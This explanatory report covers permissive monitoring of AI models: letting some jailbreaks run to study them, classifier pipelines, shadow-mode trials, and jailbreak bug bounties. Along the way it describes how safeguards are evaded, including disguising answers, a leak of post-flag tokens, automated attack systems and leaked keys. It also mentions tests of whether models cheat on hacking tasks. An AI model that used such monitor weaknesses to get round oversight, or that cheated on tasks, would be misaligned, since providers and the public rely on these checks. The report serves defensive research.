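# Permissive monitoring of AI models: letting some attacks run in order to learn how jailbreaks work

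## What permissive monitoring is and the forms it takes

Permissive monitoring means deliberately not blocking some suspected violations of an AI model's rules so that the provider, the company that runs the model and sees its traffic, can observe them. Most of these violations are jailbreaks, which are inputs or series of inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful questions in a subject area rather than just one question.

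Permissive monitoring means letting some attacks on an AI model run in order to learn how they work. If the provider blocks an attempt, it loses much of what it could have learned about the method and the person using it. If it lets the attempt run, it may give a harmful answer to someone who will use it. Fraud teams face the same choice with suspicious payments, and computer-security teams with intruders. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 period, separates preventive techniques from "monitoring-based restrictions", where a developer responds to early misuse by warning, limiting or banning the user. Permissive monitoring goes further, because the provider could have prevented the misuse and lets it proceed.

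### The path of a request

Suppose a user uses a jailbreak to ask a model how to make a toxin. The first obstacle is the model itself, because providers train their models to refuse such requests. The share of jailbreaks this training stops varies enormously. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a 2024 version of Claude, Anthropic's model, blocked only 14% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts without outside help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 97.3% of a fixed set of high-risk biology jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. This gap somewhat overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI had attacker models write those prompts specifically to defeat its past models.

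If the model starts to answer, a real-time classifier, which is a program that reads requests or answers as they occur, can block them. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs classifiers on Astra's internal activations, the numbers the network computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The check blocks the answer if it confirms the harm and otherwise lets the text resume. A fast topic filter also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity and sends any matches to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer.

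The first flag in such a system triggers a closer look. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which was tested on a month of live traffic. The first stage, which uses little compute, escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

Products differ in what they show the user at that point. When the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model handles the request instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic can also steer an answer without stopping it by adding instructions to the hidden text that the model receives with the user's message, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

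If the toxin question gets past all of this, the provider delivers the answer and, in most cases, logs the conversation. Offline monitoring, the review of logged conversations after delivery, can then find what the real-time classifier missed. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because nobody is waiting for the answer, so the provider can spend more computing power on each conversation. They can also look for patterns across many conversations that seem harmless one at a time. The logs are incomplete, however. OpenAI has promised some customers "Zero Data Retention", so it cannot always explain in detail why its monitoring of agents paused a conversation.

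The last stage of monitoring applies to the account. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The most severe response is a ban, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists extra monitoring, a more restrictive blocking configuration, loss of access to particular capabilities, and an invitation to apply for a vetted-user programme.

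A provider can choose to watch an attack at several points along this path. While the stream is on hold, the provider can let the model finish the answer and keep the text without sending it. Once the classifier has returned a verdict, the provider can record the verdict without acting on it, substitute a harmless reply, or release the answer anyway. After offline monitoring has exposed an attacker, the provider can leave the account open. Refusal training gives the provider fewer such options because most of it is fixed before the request arrives. OpenAI built an adjustable refusal boundary into Astra, but *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using it to make the model refuse more for accounts that look risky. This follows the ordinary practice of tightening restrictions as suspicion grows, which is the opposite of permissive monitoring.

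### The forms, from least to most harm released

Harm released means the expected damage from harmful answers that reached users because the provider chose not to block them. The forms below are in rough order of harm released, and the examples are invented.

Withheld output is an answer that the provider generates and grades but does not deliver. The user with the toxin question sees an ordinary refusal, while on the provider's servers the model completes the answer and a grading program finds the steps correct. The provider then knows that this jailbreak defeats the refusal training. This is a borderline case of permissive monitoring because the provider permits only the generation.

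In shadow mode, a provider runs a new classifier on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. Suppose a new malware classifier runs this way for two weeks and flags 300 suspected violations that the existing classifier let through. Users get the same answers they would have got without the trial, so it adds no harm beyond what the existing system already allowed. But if the trial continues after the provider knows the new classifier works, the provider is letting through attacks it could stop.

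A decoy answer looks useful to an attacker but contains no working harmful information. For example, a man who asks for help with an explosive might receive a page of confident instructions that don't work, and his follow-up questions might reveal what equipment he has. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes scoring such replies on how attractive they are to an attacker and how much dangerous information they contain that someone could act on. The harm released depends on the second score. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between answers that an automated judge flags as harmful and answers that a person could act on. In any form of permissive monitoring, a provider that counts flagged answers may therefore be including many that are useless to an attacker.

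In June 2026, Anthropic deployed a measure similar to the decoy. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the launch documentation of Fable 5, which said that Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models and did not make this visible to the user. The limits were meant to hinder this work rather than observe it, and Anthropic later revised the safeguards. Under such a measure, an honest user who is wrongly suspected gets a poor answer and has no reason to distrust it.

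With random release, the provider lets through a small, randomly chosen share of the requests it would otherwise block. If a classifier stops 2,000 requests a day, for example, the provider might answer ten of them and have reviewers follow those conversations to see what users do with the answers. Because the ten are chosen at random, they represent the other 1,990. Some of the answers will be genuinely harmful.

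Delayed enforcement means temporarily leaving a detected attacker's account open in order to investigate. For example, offline monitoring might find an account that uses a new jailbreak to write phishing messages. Investigators might leave it open for nine days, trace forty connected accounts, and then ban them all at once. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Bans fall under "disrupt". This order does not prove that accounts stay open during the investigation, but any deliberate delay would fall between detection and the ban.

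Delayed enforcement is riskier than random release because it lets an attacker keep getting help. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and OpenAI likewise expects such a person to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. If they are right, a single randomly released answer would help an attacker little, while an open account would provide the sustained help that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough, and in those cases this argument no longer holds.

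In the most permissive form, the provider blocks nothing and only keeps a log. If a start-up runs a chatbot with no classifier and reads the log every Friday, a jailbreak that spread on Monday will have been in use for four days before anyone notices it. The model's own refusals are the only barrier left, so the difference between 14% and 97.3% matters a great deal here. A provider can also observe unblocked behavior in a simulation, which avoids the real-world exposure. OpenAI did this to test whether its models would cheat on very hard hacking tasks, with the safeguards in "observation-only mode".

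| Form | What reaches the attacker | What the provider learns | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld output | A refusal | Whether the jailbreak would have worked | The provider, which now stores harmful text |
| Shadow mode | Whatever the existing safeguards let through | What the new classifier would have blocked | The public, at the same level as before the trial |
| Decoy answer | A plausible reply that does not work | The attacker's aims and next moves | Honest users under false suspicion; the public, if part of the decoy works |
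| Random release | A real answer, in a small share of cases | How often the blocks are right, and what follows an answer | The public |
| Delayed enforcement | Real answers until the ban | The attacker's methods, purposes and connected accounts | The people this attacker targets |
| No blocking, logging only | Everything the model does not itself refuse | Whatever reviewers find in the log | The public, with no limit set in advance |

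The order can reverse in some cases. Leaving an account open can cause less harm than a lottery if the provider's classifiers still block the worst requests. Subject matter also counts, because one genuine answer about a pathogen can do more harm than a month of unblocked spam.

### Permission and failure

A harmful answer counts as permissive monitoring only if the provider suspected the violation while it could still act and chose to let it run. If nobody noticed the answer, it is a miss. Both look the same in the log, and the provider can learn from both, so a provider can easily claim afterwards that it chose to observe an answer it had missed.

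An outage is a failure of monitoring rather than a form of permissive monitoring. Anthropic says that if its output classifiers went down and harmful queries got answers, it would regard the period as somewhat like, but worse than, one in which universal jailbreaks are available. Slow intervention is also a failure. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI accepted some delay in the design, which is different from seeing a particular action and choosing to allow it.

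Providers monitor some traffic without blocking it because their rules allow it, so letting it through does not mean tolerating a violation. In July 2026 Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use ("dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders). Its classifiers aim to block the first two groups, and they let many low-risk dual-use requests through. The later Fable 5.1 allows some searching for software flaws that Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI also block less for vetted users while still monitoring them.

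A miss is harder to tell from permission when the developer knows its safeguards have weaknesses. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of GPT-5.6, it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the ones reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI therefore launched the model expecting that jailbreaks remained. It accepted a risk of misses, but it did not permit any attacks, because nobody could yet identify them. It would have been permission if the company had left a reported jailbreak open to see who used it. A miss can also become permission partway through, if an analyst finds the conversation and decides to leave the account alone.

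### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

How many violations a provider permits and how many it merely misses depends on how good its classifier is. For example, a classifier might flag 50 of 10,000 requests, catching 16 of the 20 real violations and missing 4. The other 34 flagged requests are harmless.

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are real violations (16 of 50, or 32%). Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags (34 of 9,980, or about 0.34%). Even with a false positive rate that low, about two-thirds of flagged requests come from innocent people, because violations are so rare.

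If the provider releases one in ten of the flagged requests at random, 5 go through, and on average 1.6 of them are real violations. The 4 violations that the classifier missed also go through, but they don't count as harm released because the provider did not choose to release them.

At a stricter setting, the same classifier might flag 200 requests and catch 19 of the 20 violations, which would raise recall to 95% and lower precision to 9.5%. Anthropic deliberately makes this trade-off with its "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that it would flag more routine coding work.

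OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6, 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, come from a deliberately difficult test set, not ordinary traffic. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate, the share of all requests that the system would refuse, rightly or wrongly. In the example above, the flag rate would be 0.5%. Precision is easier to measure than recall on live traffic because reviewers need only read what the classifier flagged, whereas measuring recall also requires finding the violations it missed.

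## What blocking an attack hides, and how to learn it without releasing harm

Before a provider lets any attack through, it should find out how much it could learn without doing so. It can probably learn how jailbreaks defeat its safeguards without releasing anything harmful, but learning what the attackers want that way is much harder.

Suppose a classifier stops a man who has used a jailbreak to ask how to grow a dangerous bacterium. The provider still has his prompt and can study the method. The block hides four other things:

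- whether the model's answer would have been good enough to use;
- what he would have asked next, which might have shown how far he had got and where he was stuck;
- his final aim, since a student, a novelist and a terrorist could all send the same first question;
- which other accounts he or his associates use, because they may only start sharing the method once it works.

### Generating an answer and withholding it

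A payment company that declines a suspicious card payment usually can't find out whether it was right. The best evidence of fraud is a complaint from the real cardholder, who has no charge to report if the payment was blocked. Companies such as Stripe therefore let through a random share of the payments they would otherwise block. An AI provider has an advantage because its own computers produce the dangerous text. It can generate an answer, withhold it from the user, and examine how harmful it would have been, without releasing any harm as long as the text stays on the server.

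To learn what a blocked attack would have produced, the system would send the refusal and copy the conversation to an isolated machine, where the same model, with the same safety training and hidden instructions, would complete the answer. It should generate the answer several times, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary and a jailbreak may work on only one attempt in five. A grading program would score each answer, and the provider could then delete the text and keep the scores.

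Anthropic built a grader of this kind for a public contest in February 2025, in which people tried to get eight answers about chemical weapons past its classifiers. As *Constitutional Classifiers* explains, Claude compared each contestant's answer with one from a model without safeguards and decided whether the two shared enough detail. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions (10% on one question), and Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of all results. But a high score only means that an answer resembles the one from the model without safeguards, so an answer that repeats that model's errors still scores well.

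A good score also doesn't prove that a person could use the answer. Anthropic tested this in a trial with 24 people who had technical backgrounds but no biology experience. Each had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. With only eight people per group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

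How much an answer matters also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. When Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' way around Fable 5's safeguards, it found that weaker models, including competitors', could identify the same software flaws. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. In Anthropic's July draft, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives attackers nothing beyond what widely available tools offer, however easy it is to use. A provider could likewise compare a withheld answer with what those tools offer.

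### After the first answer

Withholding works well for one answer, but it changes what the user does next. The man with the bacterium question has now seen a refusal, so he might reword the question, try another company's model or give up. None of these shows what he would have done with working instructions.

The provider could have a second model play the attacker and continue the conversation in private. This would help show whether the jailbreak keeps working over a long exchange, which matters if a weapons project takes dozens of queries. But the model's follow-up questions would only approximate what a terrorist might ask, and they couldn't reveal the real attacker's equipment, deadline or target.

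Testing whether a captured jailbreak works on other questions is also harder than it looks. In the 2025 contest, people who already had seven of the eight answers still needed at least three hours of active work to get the last one. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. If a provider pastes new questions into a captured prompt and the attack fails, it may conclude that the jailbreak is narrow even though a persistent person could have adapted it.

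Blocked traffic still contains evidence about the people who sent it. *Constitutional Classifiers* suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them more closely. A provider can also search other accounts for the same unusual prompt, even if every attempt failed. A match may link a blocked user to a second account opened to try again. Earlier messages in a conversation sometimes reveal the user's aim. But the provider can't see how a group would have used a jailbreak that worked.

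### Attacks that got through anyway

Every classifier misses some attacks, so a provider may already have logs of real attacks that ran to the end. Reading them releases no further harm, and they include the attackers' follow-up questions. But they aren't a fair sample of the attacks that the classifier blocks, because people who get past it are likely to be more skilled, or to ask about subjects it covers badly.

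In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic planned to use offline monitoring to find jailbreaks in use and to measure how often people discovered new ones. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" this work for chemical and biological weapons because it had not found the work "actionable enough to prioritize". Anthropic also made a smaller move away from monitoring. In 2025 it said it would check whether its classifiers covered the right subjects by consulting experts and monitoring usage patterns, but the 2026 version replaces the monitoring with internal evaluations.

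Anthropic doesn't explain why the monitoring was hard to act on. The most likely reason is that real attempts to make biological weapons are so rare that staff would spend nearly all their time reading innocent or ambiguous conversations.

Anthropic did such a review after a mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant only for internal use turned off blocking on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude and stopped the system from recording flagged traffic for review. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message in the raw transcripts.

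Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. So a model can reduce a very large log to what a few people can read in a day or two. But Anthropic doesn't know how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and contractors may behave differently from the public.

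Offline monitoring may be more useful against cyberattacks, which are far more common than attempts at biological weapons. In July 2026 Anthropic listed it among the layers of protection around Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, which the company disrupted and then used to improve its safeguards. Investigations like these can reveal an attacker's aims and methods, which a blocked request often can't, but they take a lot of work. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic set a target of January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of its products. If it works, the system could follow up many of the flags that staff have no time for.

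### Paying people to attack

A provider can also invite people to attack its model through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The provider then gets a complete record of the attack, including the failed attempts and the follow-up questions, from someone who has agreed to be watched. It can use the prompts to retrain its classifiers, sometimes within days.

In May 2025 Anthropic was paying between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks that got past its real-time classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid more for jailbreaks that produced better answers and worked on a wider range of questions. Anthropic calculated that if a skilled person needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, the top payment would equal $520 an hour.

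The 50-hour figure comes from the public contest, in which 13,960 people took part and 339 got past the classifiers on at least one question. Only four succeeded on all eight questions. They spent an estimated average of 50 hours each, with a minimum of 33. Anthropic judged only one of their four jailbreaks to be truly universal and another to be borderline. It paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

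The average makes a universal jailbreak seem easier to find than it was, because it covers only the people who succeeded. The 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total. The four winners spent roughly 200 of those hours, and the other 3,500 produced no complete set of answers. In an earlier bounty on a stricter prototype, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic also cautions that the classifiers it deployed in 2025 were smaller than the ones in the contest and might be easier to beat.

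The contest did release some harm. Anyone could enter, and to pass a question, a contestant had to get an answer about chemical weapons that the grader judged detailed enough to be harmful. Anthropic's current programme is more contained. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, use a registered account on a separate copy of the model, and may ask only eight set questions about biology. A provider could reduce the risk further by showing participants a score instead of the answer, but participants would then have less information for improving their attacks.

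Rewards have risen since 2025. Anthropic's top payment was $45,000 by February 2026, and its programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that answered ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for a prompt that answered five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made this time-limited contest a permanent private programme. Members must also sign a non-disclosure agreement.

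| Programme | Date | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Universal jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | $26,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 2025 | One prompt that answers ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | New universal jailbreak, tested on eight biology questions | $45,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | One prompt that answers five biology questions | $25,000 |
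| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge | $50,000 |

The higher payments may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, but there could be other reasons. In 2025 Anthropic said it might raise its rewards if too few people took part, or if it found that universal jailbreaks were worth more elsewhere.

Bounties have also spread to cybersecurity. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty on Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Those attempts produced two jailbreaks for specific, relatively simple tasks and no universal ones, and a private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreaks. The public result is weaker evidence that the safeguards hold than the number of attempts suggests, because 1,000 hours is less than a third of the effort that produced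 one universal jailbreak in the 2025 contest. But Anthropic also had government, outside and internal testers attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and they found no universal jailbreak either. Anthropic now takes reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks from security researchers through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties. In June it said it was forming a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

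### Testing the monitors on bounty traffic

Bounties can also help a provider measure a monitor's recall, which is hard to do on ordinary traffic. Bounty participants attack openly, and a grader records each success. In 2025 Anthropic therefore planned to run its offline classifiers on the bounty traffic and see how many of the successful attackers they caught. For example, if participants get past the real-time classifier 40 times and the offline one flags 34 of those attacks, its recall on them is 85%.

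OpenAI gets some of this information through its contest rules. In the 2025 and April 2026 programmes, a winning prompt had to get the model to answer every question without triggering moderation, so any full win would also expose a gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

A monitor's recall may be much higher on bounty traffic than on criminals' traffic, because bounty participants all ask the same few questions, which Anthropic wrote and its monitors can easily detect. Participants also don't need to hide their purpose or spread their questions across several accounts to avoid a ban. Bounty traffic can't be used to measure precision, because almost everyone in it is attacking. The provider would still need to run the monitor on ordinary customers' traffic to see how many innocent people it flags.

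In other ways, contests make attackers look more capable than they are. Contestants in 2025 learned from the grader almost immediately whether an answer was good enough. A criminal would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slow and difficult. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the contest, but in normal use it could have updated them after noticing an attack. However, contestants usually moved on as soon as they passed a question, while a criminal who needed a complete answer might have kept going. Stopping early is probably one reason the contestants' answers scored below the unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions.

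Government testers get even more help. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores. They could use the scores to refine an attack, whereas a criminal would usually see only whether it worked. Tests like these are good for finding weaknesses but can't show how often criminals will find the same ones.

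Criminals may not attack the same models as bounty hunters, either. Fable 5 has the strictest cybersecurity safeguards and its own bounty, but every case in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved the Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. That could mean the safeguards worked, criminals found the other models good enough, or Anthropic missed something. Anthropic can't tell which from a bounty on Fable 5.

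### Forums and black markets

Providers can look for jailbreaks that criminals share. Anthropic pays outside companies to search public forums and the dark web for universal jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and leaked API keys (the codes that give a customer's software access to a model). It is especially interested in keys from organisations exempt from its classifiers. Knowing the market price of a jailbreak is also useful, because a bounty is unlikely to attract someone who can sell the same method for more.

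In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. As of February 2026, it knew of no public universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. The companies searching for jailbreaks hadn't found any in private spaces either, but Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the right ones.

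Providers also need to check public claims of jailbreaks. In June 2026, Kovacs reported for the trade site SecurityWeek on a researcher who said he had jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got around the safeguards to produce dangerous content. A provider that keeps logs can check such a claim by reviewing them, without leaving the supposed jailbreak open to see who uses it.

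### Vetted users

Anthropic vets users by hand before exempting them from its real-time classifiers. It checks whether their organisation is legitimate, whether it follows Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its accounts. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions, not counting users of Anthropic's product for classified government networks. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions in large organisations to individual employees who need them rather than to the whole organisation.

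Where Anthropic monitors vetted users, it can see what long, legitimate projects on dangerous subjects look like. This could help it avoid flagging other scientists, but it reveals little about attackers. Exemptions may still help indirectly, because a biologist who can apply for one has less reason to look for a jailbreak. The people who still use jailbreaks are then more likely to have something to hide.

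The risk is that the wrong person gets access. The Next Web reports that in 2026 a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included a version of Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring.

### Jailbreaks that nobody reports

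All of these substitutes could miss a jailbreak that a criminal finds and keeps secret. Anthropic thinks such a jailbreak is unlikely to stay secret for long. A criminal would have to find it well before bounty participants and other testers did. If he bought it, the seller would have to avoid every customer who might report it for the reward. In February 2026 Anthropic added that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing the known ones may also stop some that nobody has reported.

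This argument depends on bounty participants finding most jailbreaks, and recent evidence suggests that they don't. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concluded from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that the UK's AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, and doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what could be found.

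Anthropic itself has since produced stronger evidence by building an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers. It compared the system's attacks with submissions to the bounties it ran between April and September 2026, across eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. So bounty participants had missed better attacks, which a criminal with a similar system might find.

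The same result makes it harder to justify letting real attacks run to learn new techniques. A provider with such a system can produce strong attacks whenever it changes a classifier, and no outsider has to see the harmful answers. But Anthropic's system worked on the same eight questions as the bounty participants, while real attackers choose their own questions.

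## Testing a new classifier in shadow mode

The questions real attackers ask appear only in live traffic. A provider can test a new classifier on that traffic in shadow mode, without acting on its verdicts. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, added a standard setting for this, called "detect mode", to its content filters in April 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications*, 2025). In this mode, a filter reports what it detects but takes no action (AWS, *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*).

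A shadow trial leaves the existing filter on, whereas a similar-looking setting in Microsoft's cloud, "Annotate only", turns off the filter that was already blocking content. Customers need approval to use the setting, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*.

### The procedure

A trial has six steps:

1. Keep every existing block on.
2. Score live traffic with the new classifier and store the scores.
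3. Have reviewers label random samples of flagged and unflagged exchanges as violations or harmless.
4. Use the labels to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier will block.
5. Enforce the new classifier on a small share of accounts, such as 1%.
6. If the results hold up, enforce it on all traffic.

A classifier in shadow mode can score exchanges in the background. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe can run inline, where it can stop a request before the next piece of text, or in a separate queue that adds no delay. Shadow mode needs only the queue. The queue has a size limit, so the provider should record any exchanges the classifier skips when the queue is full.

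Shadow mode makes labelling easier because the new classifier doesn't cut answers off, so reviewers can read the whole answer to check whether a flag was right. If the old classifier blocks an exchange, however, reviewers have only the request, unless the provider generates the answer and withholds it from the user.

Some exchanges are hard to label. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label conversations for a probe at Reflection AI. When the model's reasoning could support either label, they left that part of the conversation unlabelled and excluded it from the evaluation. A provider running a shadow trial should count such cases separately, because a small change in the threshold would probably affect them most.

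To choose a threshold, the provider has to decide how many false alarms it will accept. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic set limits in advance. One limit allowed refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Anthropic then picked the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks within those limits. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) combined all the errors into one score for Google's model. It gave the error rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks got less weight than missed attacks.

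A threshold chosen on test data can produce a very different false positive rate on real traffic. Alfano and colleagues set their probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. At that threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless cybersecurity questions. A provider therefore can't know its own false positive rate until it runs the classifier on its own users' traffic.

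The fifth step is to test blocking, which is turned off in a shadow trial. In Anthropic's first jailbreak bounty, a bug let participants receive up to 128 tokens (pieces of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. A shadow trial would have recorded the flag as correct without revealing the bug. It also wouldn't show the delay that blocking can add. In a test by Alfano and colleagues with 64 users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, holding back each piece of text until its score arrived raised the median wait for the first piece from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

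For this step, the provider should pick accounts at random rather than individual requests. Otherwise an attacker who gets blocked can resend the same request, and it will probably be in the 99% of traffic that the new classifier doesn't block.

If the provider updates the model during the trial, the trial may have to start again. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the internal representations of one version of a model.

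### Anthropic's month-long trial

Anthropic has published the results of a shadow trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system. A probe scores every exchange using the model's activations. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the second classifier.

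The second classifier reads the answer together with the question. Anthropic's previous system read them separately, and attackers got past it by disguising answers to look harmless on their own.

The probe can raise many false alarms without causing much trouble, because each one only leads to a second reading. In this trial it escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged only about one in 110 of those exchanges. The probe also needs very little computation, because it reads activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

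The paper compares four systems:

| System | Queries refused on live traffic | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading question and answer together | 0.038% | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts |
| Two stages, without a probe | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts |
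| Two stages, with a probe | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

The new system costs about a fortieth as much to run as the single classifier and about an eighth as much as the two-stage system without a probe. A shadow trial can measure such differences, because the cost depends largely on how much ordinary traffic reaches the second stage. It can also measure the flag rate.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and those classifiers covered only chemical weapons.

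The drop is about a third when measured against the previous-generation system in the table, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic measured the systems at different times, so differences in traffic could explain some of these gaps. A provider can avoid this problem by running the old and new classifiers on the same month of traffic.

Anthropic couldn't fill in the last column of the table from a month of ordinary traffic because nobody knew which exchanges were attacks or how many attacks the system had missed. So it had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody got all eight answers.

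One jailbreak is too few to give a reliable rate. If the new system were only as strong as the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The result suggests an improvement over the previous generation, but it can't show that the new system is stronger than the two intermediate ones. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, although they needed automated tools and substantial effort.

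### An example with 10 million exchanges a day

If a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, a classifier with a flag rate of 0.05% flags 5,000 of them, and one with a flag rate of 0.38% flags 38,000. At two minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 21 full-time reviewers at the lower rate and 158 at the higher one.

Reviewers can estimate precision from a sample. If they label a random 400 of the 5,000 flagged exchanges and find 120 real violations, precision is 30%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. That means the classifier flags about 1,500 real violations a day. The labelling takes one person less than two days.

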